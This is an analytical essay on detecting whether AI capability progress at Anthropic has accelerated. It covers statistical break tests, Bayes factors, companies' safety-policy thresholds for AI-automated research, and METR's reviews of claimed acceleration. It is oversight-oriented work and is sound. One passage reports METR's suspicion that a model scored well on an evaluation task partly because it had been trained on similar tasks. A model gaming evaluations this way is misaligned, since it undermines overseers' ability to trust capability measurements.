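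According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, a scaling curve for Anthropic's models should also show a break.

### Checks on an apparent break

The easiest check is to plot the residuals. If the trend follows a parabola, the scores will tend to lie above the fitted bent line at both ends and near the bend, and below it in between. For a curve with about the same overall acceleration as the ECI, these gaps would be about 1.2 points above the line and 0.6 points below it. The scores scatter by about 2.85 points, which would hide this pattern. A jump is easier to see because the residuals change abruptly at one date.

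Comparing forecasts with later releases distinguishes the models faster, because their forecasts diverge. The parabola would be about 3.5 points above the bent line six months after the ECI data end, and about 6.6 points above it after a year. From a level of 154 in November 2025, the bent line reaches about 170 a year later and the parabola about 176. A return to the old pace of 8.3 points a year, as after a one-off jump, reaches only about 162. Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 in November 2026, which counts against a return to the old pace but does not settle whether the trend is bent or curved. The comparison is only suggestive, because the record comes from a revised version of the index.

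A single release is rarely enough to show whether a trend has broken. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, when the old trend in time horizons implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecast's median was 24 hours, to allow for the possibility that the trend had sped up. In February, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Extrapolating two and a half months from the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 6.8 hours with the old seven-month doubling time and 9.6 hours with the 89-day one. The Opus 4.6 estimate is closer to the faster trend, but its interval includes both predictions, and the Bayes factor in favour of the faster trend is at most about 2.

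Data from more models helped distinguish a jump from a faster slope at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding newer internal models made that explanation much less plausible and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts only three internal models that were better than any public one. Infobae reports that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D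 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Dropping points shows whether the result depends on a few models. The newest models and those next to the break matter most, so an analyst should drop these one at a time and in groups, as well as dropping points at random. If the break disappears without the last two releases, a one-off jump or two lucky scores could explain it. If it remains, it doesn't depend on those two releases, but this doesn't rule out a smooth curve, since a break fitted to one would also remain.

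As with a Chow test, a proposed cause is more convincing if someone specified its date before searching for the break. For time horizons, as for the ECI, most of the likely break dates in 2024 come before the release of o1-preview. Companies may already have been using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which would fit the dates better. But people suggested this explanation after seeing the dates, so it needs support from a new prediction.

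An explanation should also predict the shape of the change. A single new technique should produce a jump or an S-curve, while AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should produce a trend that keeps steepening. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration at Anthropic, but that none of them explains why it lasted. If AI's own contribution to research caused the acceleration, Anthropic's next models should be above a straight line drawn through its models since October 2025.

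## Deciding what to do when a test reports a break

People need a rule for turning a p-value or a posterior probability into a decision, ideally one they wrote before seeing the evidence. The leading AI companies have published such rules for when AI starts to speed up AI research.

### What the companies' rules require

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of three companies' policies in July 2026.

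| Policy | Pace that triggers the rule | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Double | The pace expected without significant AI contributions to research | Automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Five times, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | The model causes the speed-up |
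| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | The company has used the model to speed up AI development |

Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally made training 9 times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective, not 18. This would double the slope of an index such as the ECI. OpenAI's example is an improvement comparable to that from o1 to o3, made in four weeks. Google DeepMind gives no number, so no test could show that its threshold has been crossed.

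Anthropic's rule also applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, whatever the trend looks like.

### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that could fit all three policies: a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline for at least three months. They measure progress by comparing a company's newest record-setting model *n* with an earlier one, *k* records before it:

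$$r=\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ECI score and *t* is its release date. The earlier model must be at least three months older, and the company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline slope. The baseline has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a company that kept accelerating would raise its own baseline and might never cross the threshold.

A doubled pace produces one extra year's worth of progress in a year, and a fivefold pace produces the same extra amount in three months, so Anterola and colleagues treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules as equivalent. But a company that kept up a doubled pace for ten years would meet Anthropic's condition on speed and never cross the proposed threshold. The proposal is a minimum, and companies could adopt stricter rules.

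The high threshold does protect against noise. At the baseline used for Anthropic, 16.4 points a year, the company would normally gain 4 points in three months and would need to gain 20 to cross the threshold. Anthropic's published intervals suggest a standard error of about 2 points per score, or 3 for the difference between two scores, so the extra 16 points would be more than five standard errors. If the rate of progress only doubled, the extra gain would be 4 points, which noise could easily produce.

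These standard errors may be too small because Anthropic calculates its intervals by repeatedly leaving out a random 20% of the benchmarks. Even if the errors were twice as large, 16 points would still be almost three standard errors.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced a regular check for acceleration. Anthropic calculated its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and kept only the Claude models that had set a company record. It then used each of the three previous models in turn as a breakpoint, fitted a line to each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

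The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both increases are largely due to the high score of Mythos Preview, which was about 5.8 points above a line through the earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year. The extra 5.8 points add 16 points a year to the pace when spread over the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and 35 when spread over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

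The range from 1.86 to 4.3 shows the effect of moving the breakpoint but leaves out the noise in the scores, so it is not a confidence interval. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off Anthropic's chart and applied their own rule. Opus 4.6 was less than three months old, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5:

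$$\frac{161-145}{134/365}=43.6\ \text{points a year},\qquad \frac{43.6}{16.4}=2.66$$

Using Opus 4.6 instead, and ignoring the three-month requirement, gives 3.29. Both figures are well below 5.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the company's own threshold either, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

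### Why one new score could not settle the question

A sup-F test would not have helped in April. With trimming that leaves at least three models on each side of the break, the test could not have placed a break at Mythos Preview until Anthropic had released two more record-setting models. Without trimming, a line fitted to Mythos Preview alone would match any score perfectly.

An analyst can still test whether the new score is surprisingly far from the old line. Suppose the eight earlier models are evenly spaced and typically lie 2 points from the line. A forecast for Mythos Preview then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a gap of 5.8 points has a p-value of about 0.06. If the earlier models typically lie 1.5 points from the line, the p-value is about 0.02. A low p-value would be evidence that this score was unusual, but a lucky set of benchmarks, a one-off jump or a faster trend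 could have caused it.

A Bayesian analyst can calculate a probability for each explanation, but it will rest mostly on the prior. A one-off jump of 5 points and a doubling of the pace that began when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 would both put Mythos Preview 5 points above the old line. The new score is about 14 times more probable under either explanation than under the old trend, because the example assumes a change of almost exactly the right size. But the Bayes factor between the jump and the doubling is 1, so an analyst who thought a jump four times as likely as a doubling beforehand should still think so afterwards.

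Later models can separate the two explanations, because after a doubling the gap would grow by another 13.6 points a year.

### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line. Whatever raised Mythos Preview's score did not raise the score of every model Anthropic was building, which suggests a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size. Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview only since late February.

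In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported a score of 161.3 points for the model and 158.9 for Mythos Preview on the same fit. After Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic recalculated all the scores and put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Mythos 5 at 159.5.

| Comparison | Days between releases | Measured gain | Expected at the old pace | Expected at double the pace |
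|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 63 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 84 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

Anthropic interpreted the June result as inconsistent with acceleration that compounds from one model to the next, but the evidence was too weak for that conclusion. The gain was 2.4 points and the standard error for the difference was 3 points, which favours the old pace over a doubled one by less than 1.5 to 1. By September, the two gains together favoured the old pace by about 7 to 1, or by less than 2 to 1 if the errors are twice as large. Anthropic's September interpretation, that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole trend upwards once, was better supported but still uncertain.

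In a risk report published in August, between these two system cards, Anthropic mentioned early signs of potential acceleration and was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

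The August report also covered an unreleased "Model 2", which was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi guesses that this lead understates the model's capability, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have given it many general skills. If so, an index of general capability could fail to show an acceleration in the skills that matter most for AI research.

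Outside reviewers could examine some of the unpublished evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February risk report, Anthropic shared results of its internal monitoring for acceleration. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later judged Mythos 5 roughly on-trend. It found that Mythos 5.1 did especially well on a task about training a small language model quickly, but suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model for similar tasks.

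Much of the apparent conflict between METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace and Anthropic's September reading comes from the starting date. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Opus 4.5, and the two later gains add about 5, for a total of 21 points in 281 days. That is 27 points a year, twice the old slope of 13.6. A jump followed by the old pace can therefore look like a doubling of the pace when the measurement starts before the jump. If the old pace continued for another year, the average since November 2025 would fall to about 1.4 times the old slope. However, METR's data on newer internal models are evidence against a jump alone.

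### Setting the threshold by the costs

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for each of these models before the evidence was clear. Decision theory provides a rule for such cases. Let *p* be the posterior probability of a dangerous acceleration. Acting when there is none has a cost, C_false, such as an unnecessary delay to a product. Failing to act when there is one has another cost, C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

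$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The next table shows how strong the evidence has to be for several values of this ratio and two prior probabilities.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above | Bayes factor needed from a 5% prior | From a 20% prior |
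|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 19 | 4 |
| 4 times | 20% | 4.8 | 1 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1 | 0.21 |

A Bayes factor below 1 in this table means the prior already justifies acting, so the analyst should hold back only if the data are evidence against a break.

A fixed 5% test doesn't account for the prior or the harm from each kind of error. The example with twelve quarterly gains narrowly missed the 5% level, so someone relying on the test would do nothing. But with a 20% prior and a Bayes factor of 1.4, the posterior probability is 26%, high enough to act if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Conversely, the April 2024 break in the ECI had a p-value of about 0.04, yet an analyst who began at 10% ended at about 24%, too low to act if the two errors are equally harmful.

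Outsiders can check a fixed test, although repeating it after each release raises the false-alarm rate. A company that chooses its own prior and decides how heavily to weigh false alarms against misses can justify almost any decision. It also bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss. An outside body could set the relative weights, or the company could publish its assumptions before testing.

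The cost rule also assumes that the only options are to act now or never. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, but responding to a real break three months late costs only as much as a false alarm. If the next release were certain to show whether the break is real, waiting for it would have an expected cost of *p* × C_false, which is lower than the expected cost of acting now whenever *p* is below 50%. A single release is rarely that informative, so the right threshold is probably between 10%, which the cost rule gives, and 50%.

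A company can set different thresholds for different responses. At a 10% probability of a break, it could pay for more testing and give outside evaluators access. It could leave more expensive steps, such as postponing the next training run, until the probability is higher.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A break in a capability index does not show what caused it. Anthropic needed to know the cause in April because its rule covers only acceleration from automated research. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace.

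The most direct reason came from interviews in which the people behind the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic kept the details confidential, though it gave external reviewers more information. Anthropic had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries, and found that its contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought.

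Another reason was that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct, but it also means that by the time AI's help shows up in the index, researchers already have a more capable model to work with.

Anthropic's remaining reason concerned productivity. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress rises as a power ε of researchers' output, then

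$$\text{speed-up}=(\text{productivity uplift})^{\varepsilon}$$

A doubling at an uplift of 40 implies an ε of 0.19, so an uplift of 4 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. But if ε were 0.5, the same survey would imply a doubling. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ε, which nobody has measured well. METR also suspected that the staff had overestimated their uplift, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

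Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for breaks in the inputs to research, such as computing power, and in benchmarks of AI research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one such series, the lines of code merged per engineer per day, which stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The timing fits an AI-driven acceleration, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, especially when a model can produce them easily.

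A steady trend does not rule out a large contribution from AI either. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress was not accelerating, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not accelerating it, but in September it called its use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 without AI, AI is doubling the pace even though the index shows no break. Anthropic's rule depends on how progress with AI compares with progress without it, which neither a sup-F test nor a Bayes factor for a break can measure.

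The standard of proof for the cause also matters. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, while its September system card describes the condition as acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. "Plausible" could mean a 10% chance, whereas "likely" normally means more than 50%. The lower standard makes more sense if a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other risks, such as cyberattacks.

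A rule that depends on the cause should use the probability that the pace has doubled and that AI is responsible. METR's October interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. If we treat it as a posterior distribution, the probability that the pace has more than doubled is about 40%. With a threshold of 10%, Anthropic should then act if the chance that AI caused such a doubling, given that it happened, is above 25%. If acting wrongly is as bad as wrongly failing to act, the threshold is 50%, and the October estimate would not justify action even if AI were certainly the cause.
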